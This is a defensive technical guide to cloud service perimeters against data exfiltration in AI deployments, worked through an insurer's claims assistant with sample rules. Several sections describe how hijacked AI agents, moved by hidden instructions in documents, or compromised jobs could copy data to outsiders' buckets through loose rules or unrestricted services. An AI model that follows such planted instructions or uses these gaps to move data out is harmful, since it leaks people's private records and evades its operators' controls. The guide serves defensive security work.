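# Service perimeters against data exfiltration in cloud AI deployments

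## What a service perimeter does and why access permissions are not enough

A service perimeter is a boundary that a cloud provider enforces around a customer's projects and the provider-run services they use. Data moves freely among the projects and services inside, but a call that would cross the boundary fails unless a rule allows it. The perimeter is meant to prevent data exfiltration, the unauthorised movement of data out of an organisation's control, whether the cause is an outsider, an employee, compromised code or a misled AI agent. Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure each offer a version.

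### Managed services, permissions and private networks

Organisations that build on a cloud rent machines and also use managed services, which the provider runs and customers reach through an API (application programming interface), a published set of requests that a program can send over a network. Google Cloud's managed services include Cloud Storage, which keeps files in containers called buckets; BigQuery, a database for large-scale analysis; and Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, its AI platform, called Vertex AI until 2026. To read a file or run a model, a program sends a request to the API, and the provider's machines do the work without the customer ever logging in to them.

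Identity and access management (IAM) controls which identity may do what to which resource. In Google Cloud, an administrator grants a role, which is a set of permissions, to a person or a program. A program usually has its own identity, called a service account. An "allow policy" records the grant and is attached to a resource, such as a bucket, or to the project, folder or organisation that contains it. Everything lower in that hierarchy inherits the grant.

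A VPC (virtual private cloud) network is the customer's private network inside the cloud, where its virtual machines run. Firewall rules allow or deny traffic to and from these machines by port, tag or protocol, according to Google Cloud's *Use VPC firewall rules*. Buckets and hosted models are outside this network. A virtual machine reaches them by calling the provider's API, and any other computer with a route to the API and valid credentials can do the same.

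An AI deployment spreads valuable data across these services. Google Cloud's list of what a perimeter around Agent Platform keeps in includes the training data for custom models, the models a customer has created, the requests users send to a model, and the results of batch jobs, which run a model over many records at once. Training data may hold customer records or licensed text. A tuned model's files are easy to copy, and whoever copies them gets the benefit of the tuning without paying for it. Prompts contain whatever employees paste into them, and a system that looks up company documents before it answers adds extracts from those documents. Batch results can be the easiest for a thief to use, because the model has already sorted and labelled the records.

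Some account has to be able to read this material. A training job needs its training data to run, so its service account has permission to read the whole set. That permission remains even when administrators carefully remove others.

### One copy command

Suppose that a program running under the training job's service account issues this command:

```
gcloud storage cp gs://acme-training/tickets.jsonl gs://other-bucket/
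```

`gcloud` is Google Cloud's command-line tool, `cp` means copy, and each `gs://` address points to a bucket. The first bucket belongs to a company called Acme and the second to a stranger.

Google Cloud's *IAM permissions for gcloud storage commands* lists two main permissions that the account needs to run the command, `storage.objects.get` for the source file and `storage.objects.create` for the destination bucket. Acme granted the first for a good reason. Acme can't grant or refuse the second, because a bucket's owner controls its allow policy, and the stranger who owns this bucket lets Acme's account write to it. Both checks pass because IAM has confirmed who is acting and that each owner consents. Neither check compares the two owners or detects that the file is leaving the company.

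IAM has an optional feature that narrows this gap. By default, an identity can use any Google Cloud resource whose owner grants it access, including resources in other organisations. Google Cloud's *Principal access boundary policies* explains how an administrator can limit the organisation's identities to a listed set of resources. Acme could use such a policy to keep its service accounts from accessing buckets outside the organisation. However, the policy blocks only the permissions that its version supports, and an administrator must update it to cover new ones. It also applies only to Acme's own identities, so it doesn't block an outside account that someone at Acme has given access by mistake.

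Google Cloud's firewall does no better. It tracks a connection by its source and destination addresses, ports and protocol. *VPC Service Controls Explained*, by the cloud consultant Knoll, points out that all access to Cloud Storage goes through the single host name storage.googleapis.com, so Acme's bucket and the stranger's look the same at the network level. The bucket's name is inside the encrypted request, so rules based on addresses and ports can't use it to distinguish the two. Blocking the host name would cut the training job off from its own data. When a file is copied directly from one bucket to another, only the request passes through Acme's network, so a monitor that watches for large transfers would measure little outbound traffic.

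*Cloud Data Exfiltration via GCP Storage Buckets and How to Prevent It*, by the security testing firm Praetorian, describes a customer that restricted outbound traffic from its containers but had to leave the storage domain open because the containers wrote to buckets. All customers' buckets share that domain, so the exception also let the containers send data to other customers' buckets, which defeated the restrictions.

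Acme might not find out afterwards, either. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage threat model report*, updated in May 2026, warns that logging of object reads and writes is off by default, so a customer that has not turned it on may have no audit record of the copy.

### A second, independent check

A service perimeter adds the missing comparison between source and destination. In Google Cloud's system, a copy between two buckets succeeds if both are in the same perimeter and fails if one of them is outside. Acme's command fails for this reason, whatever permissions the account holds. *Securing agentic AI with perimeter guardrails* (Bhangale, 2026) gives a similar example, a copy from BigQuery to an outsider's project. The firewall allows the copy because it looks like ordinary encrypted web traffic, and IAM allows it because the service account is authorised, but the perimeter denies it because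 the destination project is outside. Bhangale is a Google Cloud product manager announcing features of the product, but the reasoning follows from the information available to each control.

The perimeter restricts access in both directions. A virtual machine inside it can read and write a storage bucket inside but cannot reach one outside, and a machine outside cannot reach a bucket inside. Google Cloud applies the boundary to calls from the internet, calls from virtual machines, and traffic between managed services. Traffic between managed services never crosses the customer's network, so the customer's own firewalls cannot block it.

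A perimeter does not grant access, so an account inside it still needs IAM permission for every file it opens. A request has to satisfy both systems, which is why Google recommends using them together. Having both matters most for data moving within the perimeter, because the perimeter does not restrict that movement. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the default identity behind an agent on Vertex AI could read every storage bucket in the customer's project. A perimeter can stop a compromised agent from copying those files to an outsider's bucket, but not from reading them or copying them to a place inside the perimeter where more people can open them. The remedy for these remaining risks is a narrower IAM role.

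### The three threats

Google Cloud's documentation names three ways of losing data that a perimeter helps to prevent. One is the use of stolen credentials from outside the perimeter. Someone who obtains a service account's key can sign in from any computer and read whatever the account can read, because IAM treats them as the account. AI services are exposed to this by default. According to Google Cloud, anyone with the right permissions can reach Agent Platform's public APIs from the internet, and adding a private connection does not close the public one. Once the platform is on the perimeter's list of protected services, calls from the internet fail even with a valid key. Calls from the customer's own staff also fail, whether made through the web console or by programs, until an administrator writes a rule that admits them. The perimeter does not block calls from a thief who has taken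 over a machine in its own network, because they come from an approved place, but it can still restrict where the data goes next.

The destination check also matters when an insider or compromised code that already has permission to read the data tries to copy it out. The destination can be as ordinary as a personal cloud account. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, trial evidence showed that Linwei Ding, then a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than two thousand pages of the company's AI trade secrets to a personal Google Cloud account in 2022 and 2023. A jury convicted him in January 2026. In August a judge acquitted him of the espionage charges but upheld the conviction for trade-secret theft, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft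 Trial*. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. It is unclear whether a perimeter would have stopped the uploads, because the department describes files leaving Google's network, and a perimeter controls calls to managed services, not every document an employee can open.

Compromised code is the closer fit, and the code doesn't have to copy the data itself. Several managed services move data on a customer's behalf, and Google Cloud's threat model covers scheduled transfer jobs, data-processing pipelines, backup tools and log exports. In each case, someone who can influence the job's settings or input can change where the output goes, and the job then runs with its own broad permissions. The report recommends a perimeter for each, along with tight control over who can edit the jobs. AI agents add another route,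 because text that an agent reads can change what it does. A hidden instruction in a document may lead an agent to send internal data to an outsider, and as Bhangale notes, IAM detects nothing unusual if the agent has the permissions.

Data can leak even when nobody inside an organisation has done anything wrong. Amiad's *Kicking the Bucket*, a write-up from the firm Focal Security, reported flaws in Gemini Enterprise, Vertex AI and Cloud Run, Google's service for running containers. All three could use storage buckets with predictable names without checking who owned them. Bucket names are unique across all of Google Cloud, so an outsider who registered the expected name first could have received the data or tampered with what the service later read back. Google fixed the flaws before anyone exploited them. For the Gemini Enterprise flaw, *CVE-2026-1727* (2026), an entry from Spain's national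 cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists all versions after 12 December 2025 as protected. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* covered the Vertex AI flaw in February 2026. Neither notice lists any action for customers to take. Amiad includes perimeters among the safeguards against this kind of mistake, along with checking ownership before use. The flaws are a good argument for a check that does not depend on each program, including the provider's own, verifying who owns the bucket it writes to.

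The remaining threat in the documentation is a mistake in the permissions themselves. If an administrator grants a read role on a bucket to "allUsers", a built-in group that means everyone on the internet, IAM will let anyone read the bucket's contents. A perimeter still denies requests from networks that no rule admits, so the mistake does not immediately cause a leak. The perimeter is a backstop, and a more direct remedy is Google Cloud's public access prevention setting, which an organisation can enforce across all of its buckets.

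### What the boundary leaves uncovered

A perimeter checks only the services that an administrator has listed. VPC Service Controls covers more than a hundred services, according to Google Cloud's product page, but Knoll notes that no keyword restricts them all, so someone has to update the list as Google adds more. VPC Service Controls cannot check some services at all, and the customer has to block the routes to those by other means.

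A service perimeter controls metadata less strictly than data. Google Cloud defines data as the content of a resource, such as what is in a stored file, and metadata as the attributes of the resource or its container, such as a bucket's name. The perimeter controls the movement of data and some access to metadata, but in some cases metadata can leave unchecked, and Google advises customers to control access to it through IAM, with custom roles if needed. For example, if a bank names a bucket after an unannounced acquisition target, the name may get out even if the documents in the bucket stay inside the perimeter.

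The perimeter also does not block third-party services on the internet. It governs calls to Google Cloud's own managed services, so a program that can connect to another company's server can send data there without the perimeter checking it. In an example in Bhangale's post, the perimeter stops a hijacked agent from sending data to an external webhook (a web address that accepts incoming data), but this is possible only if something else has blocked the agent's access to the internet. For much of Agent Platform, Google Cloud does this by removing default internet access from the environment that hosts the customer's jobs once the project is in a perimeter. It does not do this for an agent on the customer's own virtual machine, whose internet access needs separate controls.

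### Three providers, three constructions

In Google Cloud's version, VPC Service Controls, an administrator lists the projects and services to protect and writes ingress and egress rules for the exceptions. Despite the name, it works for customers that have no VPC network.

AWS uses the term "data perimeter" for a set of organisation-wide permission policies that ensure only trusted identities reach trusted resources from expected networks. Microsoft describes Azure's "network security perimeter" as a logical boundary around managed resources outside the customer's virtual networks. In enforced mode, this perimeter denies all public traffic in or out unless an access rule allows it.

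## Choosing which projects and services go inside the perimeter

Omitting a project or service from a perimeter exposes data, and including the wrong one can stop a program that the business needs.

### An insurer's claims assistant

An insurer's staff might ask an AI assistant about open claims, such as whether a policy covers a burst pipe. The assistant uses two Google Cloud projects. The `claims-data` project holds letters, photographs and medical reports in Cloud Storage, and tables of claims and payments in BigQuery. The `claims-ai` project holds a model endpoint (the address that receives prompts), a search index of the documents, and an agent (a program that uses the model to choose what to look up before answering).

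Google Cloud's blueprint for enterprise AI separates data from AI in much the same way. A data owner controls the source data, and data scientists can get permission to read it but not to change it.

A third project, `build`, tests new versions of the agent and deploys them to `claims-ai` from outside the perimeter. The assistant also needs a partner company's model file to rank search results. The file is in a bucket in the partner's Google Cloud organisation, and the insurer has permission to read it.

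### Taking an inventory of the flows

A new perimeter can block calls that the business depends on. Google Cloud's *Best practices for enabling VPC Service Controls* warns that enabling the controls carelessly can cause an outage, and advises teams to document all valid access before configuring anything. For each flow, the insurer should record the caller, where the call comes from, the service, the method (the operation requested), the resource, and whether the flow is legitimate. Rules can match on most of these details, so a good inventory can also serve as a first draft of the rules.

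The insurer's inventory might begin like this:

| Caller | Called from | Service | Method | Resource | Legitimate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indexing job's service account | `claims-ai` | Cloud Storage | Read a file | Documents in `claims-data` | Yes |
| Agent's service account | `claims-ai` | BigQuery | Query a table | Claims tables in `claims-data` | Yes |
| Agent's service account | `claims-ai` | Agent Platform | Send a prompt | Model endpoint in `claims-ai` | Yes |
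| Data scientist | Head office network | Agent Platform | Test the model in the web console | Model endpoint in `claims-ai` | Yes |
| Deployment service account | `build` | Agent Platform | Deploy a new version | Agent in `claims-ai` | Yes |
| Import job's service account | `claims-ai` | Cloud Storage | Read a file | Model file in the partner's bucket | Yes |
| Import job's service account | `claims-ai` | Cloud Storage | Write a file | Partner's bucket | No |
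| Reporting service account | A finance project | BigQuery | Query a table once a month | Claims tables in `claims-data` | Yes, but move it inside |

The inventory lists the import job twice, with the same account, service and bucket, and only the method differs. The insurer wants the job to read from the bucket but not write to it. If the inventory left out the method, an administrator might allow both, and the job could then send claims documents to the partner.

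An attempt to write data outside the perimeter may be longstanding application behaviour rather than an attack. InfoQ's *Preventing Data Exfiltration*, an engineer's account of deploying perimeters at a large financial technology company, describes a payment application that tried to write its logs to a bucket in another organisation. The engineer and the application's team spent six weeks changing the application instead of allowing an exception. It now keeps its logs inside the perimeter, and an authorised process exports cleaned copies.

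The monthly report is the kind of data flow that inventories miss. At the same company, business dashboards stopped updating three weeks after the perimeter took effect because a batch job was reading BigQuery from outside. Testing had missed the job because it ran only once a month. The lasting fix was to run such jobs under accounts inside the perimeter, and the insurer can likewise move its report into `claims-data`.

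No single source shows every flow, so the engineer combined Google's inventory of cloud resources, logs of calls between services, and interviews with the teams. The engineer suggests allowing four to six weeks for this in a large organisation. The worst surprise was finding dozens of undocumented uses of service accounts, many of them years old, in systems whose original teams had moved on. Logging of file reads is off by default, so the insurer should turn it on before starting this work.

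At this stage, it is enough to describe methods in plain words. One call can trigger another, as when BigQuery loads a table from Cloud Storage to run a query. Google Cloud's *Ingress and egress rules* therefore recommends collecting the exact method names from a dry run, which logs the calls a perimeter would deny without blocking them.

### Which projects qualify

Google Cloud gives two reasons to keep a project out of a perimeter. The project may neither hold sensitive data nor use any from other projects, or it may depend on a service that VPC Service Controls doesn't support, and so might stop working inside. In the second case, it is better to move the part that needs the unsupported service into its own project, so that the rest can stay protected.

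`claims-data` belongs inside the perimeter, and so does `claims-ai`, because its agent reads the documents and its search index contains extracts from them. `build` can stay outside because it handles only code and test data. Google lists deployment tools outside the perimeter among the common cases that an inventory should cover. Someone who takes over `build` could deploy an altered agent, which would then run inside with the agent's permissions. Moving `build` inside would not prevent this, and it would let every program in `build` call the claims services without an access rule. Keeping `build` outside and writing a narrow rule for one deployment account is safer.

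Some deployment tools restrict this choice. Infrastructure Manager, for example, is a Google service that creates cloud resources from configuration files. According to Google Cloud's *Supported products and limitations*, its service account, storage bucket and pool of worker machines must all be in the same perimeter. An insurer that used it would have to plan the `build` project to meet that requirement.

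The partner's bucket cannot go inside the perimeter because the insurer's perimeters cover only projects in its own organisation. The import job will need an egress rule to read from it.

Google Cloud requires `claims-ai` to join the perimeter before anyone creates model endpoints or deploys agents in the project. Deploying a model to an endpoint that predates the perimeter fails, so that mistake is easy to notice. An agent that predates the perimeter keeps working, but the perimeter doesn't protect it and it can still reach the public internet. If the assistant is already running, the insurer should create a new endpoint and redeploy the agent after `claims-ai` joins.

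### One perimeter or several

Google Cloud recommends a single large perimeter, which it considers more effective against exfiltration than several smaller ones. A single perimeter is also less work because administrators mainly manage access from the internet, without having to manage traffic between perimeters.

If `claims-data` and `claims-ai` each had their own perimeter, the agent's BigQuery query alone would need three rules when run as a job in `claims-ai`. The perimeter around `claims-ai` would need an egress rule to reach the tables. The perimeter around `claims-data` would need an ingress rule for the agent and an egress rule because the job that uses the tables is in a project outside that perimeter. Each rule is an exception that someone can write too broadly.

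Using several perimeters lets an organisation also restrict the movement of data between its own projects. If the insurer put all its projects in one perimeter, a hijacked agent with broad permissions could copy medical reports to a marketing bucket. The InfoQ engineer prefers broad perimeters arranged by sensitivity, with no egress for payment processing, controlled egress for customer analytics, and looser rules for development and testing. The engineer advises against a separate perimeter for each region because it adds complexity but not security.

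Google accepts that some organisations need more than one perimeter. Its examples include data under the payment card industry's security standard, and separate customers or partners that an organisation hosts. For hosted customers, Google asks whether moving data from one to another would count as exfiltration, which is a good test for any two projects. Moving claims data between `claims-data` and `claims-ai` would not, because the assistant exists to do that. A perimeter boundary between them would need exceptions for the same flows that a hijacked agent would use.

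The answer would change if the insurer began sharing anonymised claims with researchers. Google Cloud's *Secure data exchange with ingress and egress rules* describes a similar case with health records. The identifiable records and the anonymised copies are in separate perimeters. Rules let the project with the identifiable records write to the project with the anonymised copies, which can write to the partner. No rule connects the partner to the identifiable records.

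### Three perimeters on a shared network

Google's AI documentation also has a more divided design for Shared VPC, in which a host project owns a network and other projects, called service projects, run machines on sections of it called subnets. Google Cloud's *Allow multicloud access to protected resources from private endpoint* puts the host and service projects in one large perimeter. The subnets belong only to the host project, so if the perimeter contained just a service project, that project's machines would appear to be outside it.

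Rules that recognise private network addresses can now separate projects that share a network. In Google Cloud's *Allow access to protected resources from private endpoint*, the host project has its own perimeter, one service project is in a high-trust perimeter, and two more are in a low-trust perimeter. An access level (a named set of conditions that a rule can require) identifies each project's subnet. The high-trust perimeter has a rule admitting its own project's subnet but none admitting the low-trust subnets, so a compromised machine in a low-trust project can't call the high-trust project's models.

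This separation requires seven rules and three access levels for four projects, plus another access level if staff use the web console. All seven rules accept any identity, so the design relies on network addresses and IAM to distinguish callers. Services can also break when host and service projects are in different perimeters, according to the entry for a file-storage product in Google Cloud's list of supported products.

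Google Cloud's *Private connectivity for RAG-capable generative AI applications*, last reviewed in December 2025, describes a design with a single perimeter around an application much like the insurer's. The application uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The design has separate projects for processing documents, running the model and handling users' requests, and IAM permissions separate the parts of the deployment.

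The insurer should also put `claims-data` and `claims-ai` in one perimeter, along with its Shared VPC host project if it has one. The three-perimeter design would be worth the extra rules if teams also ran experimental, less trusted code on the same network.

### Why a bridge admits more than a rule

According to Google Cloud's *Service perimeter details and configuration*, a project can belong to only one perimeter, even if two perimeters need it, as with a central log store. Google's solution is to give the log project its own perimeter and write egress rules that allow the other perimeters only to add log entries there.

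An older solution is a perimeter bridge, which connects projects in different perimeters. Google Cloud's *Sharing across perimeters with bridges* describes it as bidirectional, with equal access for the projects on each side. The command that creates a bridge takes a list of projects to connect and has no option to specify a caller, method or direction.

An ingress rule on `claims-ai` can admit one deployment account, from `build` only, to the methods it needs. If the insurer instead gave `build` its own perimeter and bridged it to `claims-ai`, deployments would work, but any program in `build` with the right IAM permissions could also read files in `claims-ai`, and a hijacked agent could copy extracts from claims documents to a bucket in `build`. Google suggests using IAM to control the direction of access across a bridge, but then the perimeter would no longer protect against a mistake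 in IAM.

If project A has a bridge to B, and B has one to C, data still can't pass directly from A to C. Bridges also can't connect different organisations, so one wouldn't help with the partner's model file. Google advises against designs with multiple bridges and says ingress and egress rules can replace them.

### Delegating control with scoped policies

A large insurer may want its claims division to manage its own perimeter. Google Cloud keeps perimeters and access levels in a container called an access policy. An organisation can have only one policy that covers all of it, but Google Cloud's *Scoped policies* explains how to add others that each cover a single folder or project. The central administrator could create a policy for the claims folder and give the division's security team control of it. The team could then edit the perimeters and access levels in that policy and let colleagues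 edit them, but it couldn't create new policies or widen the scope of its own.

The team's perimeters could protect only projects in the claims folder, but their rules could allow access to projects elsewhere. Delegation would therefore let the team make exceptions, so the central team should review any egress rule that the division writes.

A project can still be in only one perimeter across all policies. If the central team has already put `claims-ai` in an organisation-wide perimeter, the division can't add it to another. Deleting the folder during a reorganisation also deletes its policy. Google Cloud's *Create a scoped access policy* notes that nobody can change a policy's scope after creating it. Changing the scope therefore requires deleting the policy and creating a new one, so the insurer should plan for the time its projects will spend without a perimeter.

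### Which services to restrict

Google calls the services listed in a perimeter "restricted services." Programs inside the perimeter can still use these services with resources that are also inside. Google Cloud recommends restricting every service that perimeters support, and reviewing and justifying any exception, but its Agent Platform documentation allows for customers who want to restrict only that platform's APIs.

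Restricting a service that nobody uses across the boundary interrupts nothing, while leaving it unrestricted keeps a route open. This weakens the case for a short list of restricted services, whose main attraction is fewer blocked calls to investigate. Suppose the insurer left Pub/Sub, Google's service for passing messages between programs, off its list because the assistant doesn't use it. Its perimeter would then not block a subscription between the insurer and another organisation. If both organisations restricted Pub/Sub, each would have to write a rule before one could subscribe to the other's messages.

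Cloud Storage is the most serious omission for an AI deployment. In the typical architecture that Google Cloud describes, it holds the training data, the model files and the data that a working model processes. An administrator who thinks of the perimeter as protection for "the AI" might restrict only Agent Platform. Assuming that IAM permits each call and that nobody has written any rules yet, the results would be:

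| Call | Only Agent Platform restricted | Cloud Storage restricted too |
|---|---|---|
| Someone on the internet uses a stolen key to send the model a prompt | Denied | Denied |
| The same person downloads documents from `claims-data` | Allowed | Denied |
| A hijacked job in `claims-ai` copies the documents to a stranger's bucket | Allowed | Denied |
| The import job reads the partner's model file | Allowed | Denied until a rule allows it |

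The shorter list protects the model but not the medical reports. The gap is hard to notice because the perimeter doesn't check calls to Cloud Storage and so records no violations. Adding `storage.googleapis.com` to the list closes the gap. BigQuery needs its own entry, `bigquery.googleapis.com`, to protect the claims tables.

Google Cloud's *Secure enterprise foundation controls* lists seventeen APIs to restrict for generative AI, including Agent Platform, Cloud Storage, BigQuery, Pub/Sub, Secret Manager (which stores passwords and keys) and Cloud Build (which builds and deploys software). The list is best read as a minimum because it omits Cloud Logging, which Google restricts in its shared-log example, and Compute Engine (Google's virtual machine service), which the three-perimeter design restricts. That design restricts only Compute Engine and Agent Platform to keep the example small,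 so copying it unchanged leaves Cloud Storage open.

The insurer can now create its perimeter, starting with a dry run. Google Cloud's command takes this form:

```
gcloud access-context-manager perimeters dry-run create ClaimsPerimeter \
  --perimeter-title="Claims assistant" \
  --perimeter-type="regular" \
  --perimeter-resources=projects/1111,projects/2222 \
  --perimeter-restricted-services=SERVICES \
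  --policy=POLICY_NUMBER
```

The two project numbers stand for `claims-data` and `claims-ai`, because the command doesn't accept project names. `SERVICES` stands for a comma-separated list of all supported services. If the insurer enforced this perimeter as it is, the indexing job and the agent could still reach the claims data. The data scientist's tests, the deployments from `build` and the read from the partner's bucket would fail, because each needs a rule.

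## Writing ingress and egress rules

An ingress rule lets a client (the program that sends a request) outside the perimeter call a resource inside it. An egress rule covers calls that involve both a client or resource inside the perimeter and a resource outside it. Google Cloud defines both by the direction of the request, not of the data, which makes the names easy to misread. If someone on a laptop outside the perimeter downloads a medical report from the insurer's `claims-data` project, the download needs an ingress rule because the request enters the perimeter, even though the report leaves it. A carelessly written ingress rule can therefore leak data from a perimeter that has no egress rules.

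| Call | Rule needed | Data moves |
|---|---|---|
| A laptop outside downloads a file from `claims-data` | Ingress | Out |
| The laptop uploads a file to `claims-data` | Ingress | In |
| The import job inside reads a file in the partner's bucket | Egress | In |
| The import job writes a file to the partner's bucket | Egress | Out |
| The laptop copies a file from `claims-data` to the partner's bucket | Both | Out |
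| The laptop queries the claims tables through a BigQuery job in an outside project | Both | Out |

A call needs both an ingress and an egress rule when the client is outside the perimeter and the call involves one resource inside it and another outside. The ingress rule covers the client, and the egress rule covers the outside resource. This is easy to miss in BigQuery, which runs every query as a job in a project that may not be the one holding the tables. An analyst outside the perimeter needs only an ingress rule if she runs the job in `claims-data`, which is inside. If she runs the same query from her own project, which is outside, she also needs an egress rule.

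### How the perimeter matches a request

Every rule has a "from" block that describes the caller and a "to" block that describes what the caller may do. The "from" block lists identities, either individually or as a broad type such as all service accounts. It can also list the sources a request may come from, which can be projects, access levels or, in ingress rules only, single VPC networks. The "to" block lists services, the methods or permissions allowed on each, and the projects that hold the resources.

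A request must satisfy both blocks of a rule, but it only has to satisfy one ingress rule to get in. The same applies to egress rules. A new rule can therefore only add access. Adding a strict rule next to a loose one does not restrict access, because requests that fail the strict rule still pass the loose one. An administrator has to edit or delete the loose rule instead.

Two rules that each match only part of a request cannot combine to allow it. If one ingress rule names an analyst but not the method she uses, and another names the method but not the analyst, the perimeter denies her call.

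### Copying between two perimeters

When a call involves two perimeters, both have to allow it. Google Cloud gives the example of a client and bucket *a* in perimeter A, and bucket *b* in perimeter B. To copy files both ways, the client needs three rules:

| Perimeter | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | Egress to the project with bucket *b* | The client and bucket *a* are inside A, and bucket *b* is outside |
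| B | Egress to the project with bucket *a* | Bucket *b* is inside B, and bucket *a* is outside |
| B | Ingress for the client | The client is outside B |

Perimeter A needs no ingress rule because the client is already inside it. Copying from *a* to *b* requires the same rules as copying from *b* to *a*, so someone who wants to allow only one direction must limit the methods the rules permit.

Both perimeters must allow a request, so the stricter rule applies. In Google Cloud's health-records example, the perimeter around the identifiable records has an egress rule that allows every Cloud Storage method on the anonymised project. The anonymised perimeter's ingress rule allows only two write methods, so the project with the identifiable records can add files there but can't read them. This works when one organisation manages both perimeters, but the insurer shouldn't rely on a partner's rules,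 because the partner can change them without telling anyone.

### Three rules for the claims assistant

The rules require project numbers, so the examples below use 1111 for `claims-data`, 2222 for `claims-ai`, 3333 for `build` and 9999 for the partner's project.

The deployment account in `build` has to install new versions of the agent in `claims-ai`:

```yaml
- title: Deploy the agent from build
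  ingressFrom:
    identities:
    - serviceAccount:deployer@build.iam.gserviceaccount.com
    sources:
    - resource: projects/3333
  ingressTo:
    operations:
    - serviceName: aiplatform.googleapis.com
      methodSelectors:
      - method: DEPLOY_METHOD
    resources:
    - projects/2222
```

`DEPLOY_METHOD` stands for the method that the deployment tool calls. The command `gcloud access-context-manager supported-services describe aiplatform.googleapis.com` lists the Agent Platform methods that can be specified in a rule, and a dry run shows which ones the tool uses. If the tool also uploads files to a bucket in `claims-ai`, the rule needs a second operation for Cloud Storage.

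A project listed as an ingress source matches only requests from VPC networks that belong to that project. If `build` uses a network from a Shared VPC host project, requests from its machines come from the host project's network and won't match `projects/3333`.

A loose version of the rule would also make deployments work, which is why people write it:

```yaml
- ingressFrom:
    identityType: ANY_SERVICE_ACCOUNT
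    sources:
    - resource: projects/3333
  ingressTo:
    operations:
    - serviceName: aiplatform.googleapis.com
      methodSelectors:
      - method: "*"
    resources:
    - "*"
```

Any service account on the `build` network could then call any Agent Platform method that its IAM permissions allow in both claims projects. That includes accounts that run unfinished test code.

The insurer's claims analysts query the claims tables from head office. Their rule needs an access level that recognises the office by its public internet addresses. The administrator puts the address range in a file:

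```yaml
- ipSubnetworks:
  - 203.0.113.0/24
```

The command `gcloud access-context-manager levels create head_office --title="Head office" --basic-level-spec=level.yaml` turns the file into an access level, which the rule can then require:

```yaml
- title: Analysts query the claims tables
  ingressFrom:
    identities:
    - group:claims-analysts@insurer.example
    sources:
    - accessLevel: accessPolicies/POLICY_NUMBER/accessLevels/head_office
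  ingressTo:
    operations:
    - serviceName: bigquery.googleapis.com
      methodSelectors:
      - permission: bigquery.jobs.create
      - permission: bigquery.tables.getData
      - permission: bigquery.tables.get
      - permission: bigquery.tables.list
      - permission: bigquery.datasets.get
    resources:
    - projects/1111
```

Google Cloud lists the five permissions for reading a BigQuery dataset. Rules for most services use method names, but rules for BigQuery use permissions because one of its methods, RunQuery, can perform different actions on several kinds of resource. A rule that allowed RunQuery would allow queries that change a table as well as queries that only read it.

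Even this narrow rule lets data out. The analysts' query results appear on laptops outside the perimeter, where the perimeter can't control what happens to them. The insurer accepts that risk for a few people reading a few tables, so the rule should allow only that access.

The loose version closely follows a sample in Google Cloud's *VPC Service Controls for BigQuery*:

```yaml
- ingressFrom:
    identityType: ANY_IDENTITY
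    sources:
    - accessLevel: accessPolicies/POLICY_NUMBER/accessLevels/head_office
  ingressTo:
    operations:
    - serviceName: bigquery.googleapis.com
      methodSelectors:
      - method: "*"
    resources:
    - "*"
```

The sample shows how to limit access to an address range. If copied into production, it leaves every other restriction to IAM. Google Cloud's *Context-aware access with ingress rules* has an example of intermediate strictness, which admits any user account but only from trusted devices and only to read table data. Google Cloud says that conditions on the type of device or its operating system require a Chrome Enterprise Premium licence. The data scientist who tests the model from head office needs a rule structured like the analysts', with Agent Platform as the service and `claims-ai` as the project.

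The import job needs an egress rule, because its client is inside and the partner's bucket is outside:

```yaml
- title: Import the partner's ranking model
  egressFrom:
    identities:
    - serviceAccount:import-job@claims-ai.iam.gserviceaccount.com
  egressTo:
    operations:
    - serviceName: storage.googleapis.com
      methodSelectors:
      - method: google.storage.objects.get
    resources:
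    - projects/9999
```

The rule allows reading but not writing, so the job can't send claims documents to the partner. It doesn't limit the job to one file, because rules identify Cloud Storage resources by project, not by bucket. The partner therefore has to grant the import account access only to the bucket that holds the model file. If the partner has its own perimeter, the partner also needs an ingress rule that admits the account.

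Some programs list a bucket's contents before they read from it, and this rule would block them. Atlan, a company that sells a catalogue of an organisation's data, asks some customers for an egress rule so that BigQuery can read files in an Atlan bucket. The rule allows three read-only methods, `google.storage.objects.get`, `google.storage.objects.list` and `google.storage.buckets.get`. The insurer should add the last two only if the import job fails without them.

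The loose version is the most dangerous of the three:

```yaml
- egressFrom:
    identityType: ANY_IDENTITY
  egressTo:
    operations:
    - serviceName: storage.googleapis.com
      methodSelectors:
      - method: "*"
    resources:
    - "*"
```

The rule would allow the model file import, but it would also let a hijacked job copy every medical report it can read to an outsider's storage bucket.

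### Counting what each rule admits

A rule admits every combination of the identities, methods and projects it lists, so multiplying the number of each gives a rough measure of how broad the rule is. Suppose 20 service accounts work in `build`, the analysts' group has 8 members, 500 people with company accounts work at head office, and a rule can name 50 methods or permissions for each service. The figures are made up, but their proportions are realistic for a medium-sized company.

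| Rule | Identities | Methods or permissions | Projects | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment, narrow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deployment, loose | At least 20 | 50 | 2 | At least 2,000 |
| Analysts, narrow | 8 | 5 | 1 | 40 |
| Analysts, loose | At least 500 | 50 | 2 | At least 50,000 |
| Import, narrow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Import, loose | Everyone inside | 50 | Every project in Google Cloud | No practical limit |

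IAM will refuse most of these combinations, but the perimeter offers no second check on any of them.

The multiplication is also a reason not to merge rules. If the insurer put the analysts and the data scientist in one rule, it would allow 108 combinations (9 identities × 6 methods or permissions × 2 projects), compared with 41 under separate rules. For example, the merged rule would let the data scientist query the claims tables, which the insurer had not decided to allow.

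A rule can name IAM roles instead of methods and permissions. This option became generally available in April 2026. Google Cloud's *Configure IAM roles in ingress and egress rules* advises using only roles that contain supported permissions. Naming a role can replace a long list, but the rule then covers every permission in the role, so administrators should review those permissions first.

The insurer saves its ingress rules in one file and its egress rules in another, and loads them into the dry run:

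```
gcloud access-context-manager perimeters dry-run update ClaimsPerimeter \
  --set-ingress-policies=ingress.yaml \
  --set-egress-policies=egress.yaml \
  --policy=POLICY_NUMBER
```

Each `--set` option replaces the whole list of rules. A file that contains only the newest rule will delete the others.

### Mistakes that leave the perimeter too open

A rule that is too loose causes no errors and adds no entries to the perimeter's log of denied requests, so these mistakes tend to go unnoticed until someone reads the rules or tests a call that should fail.

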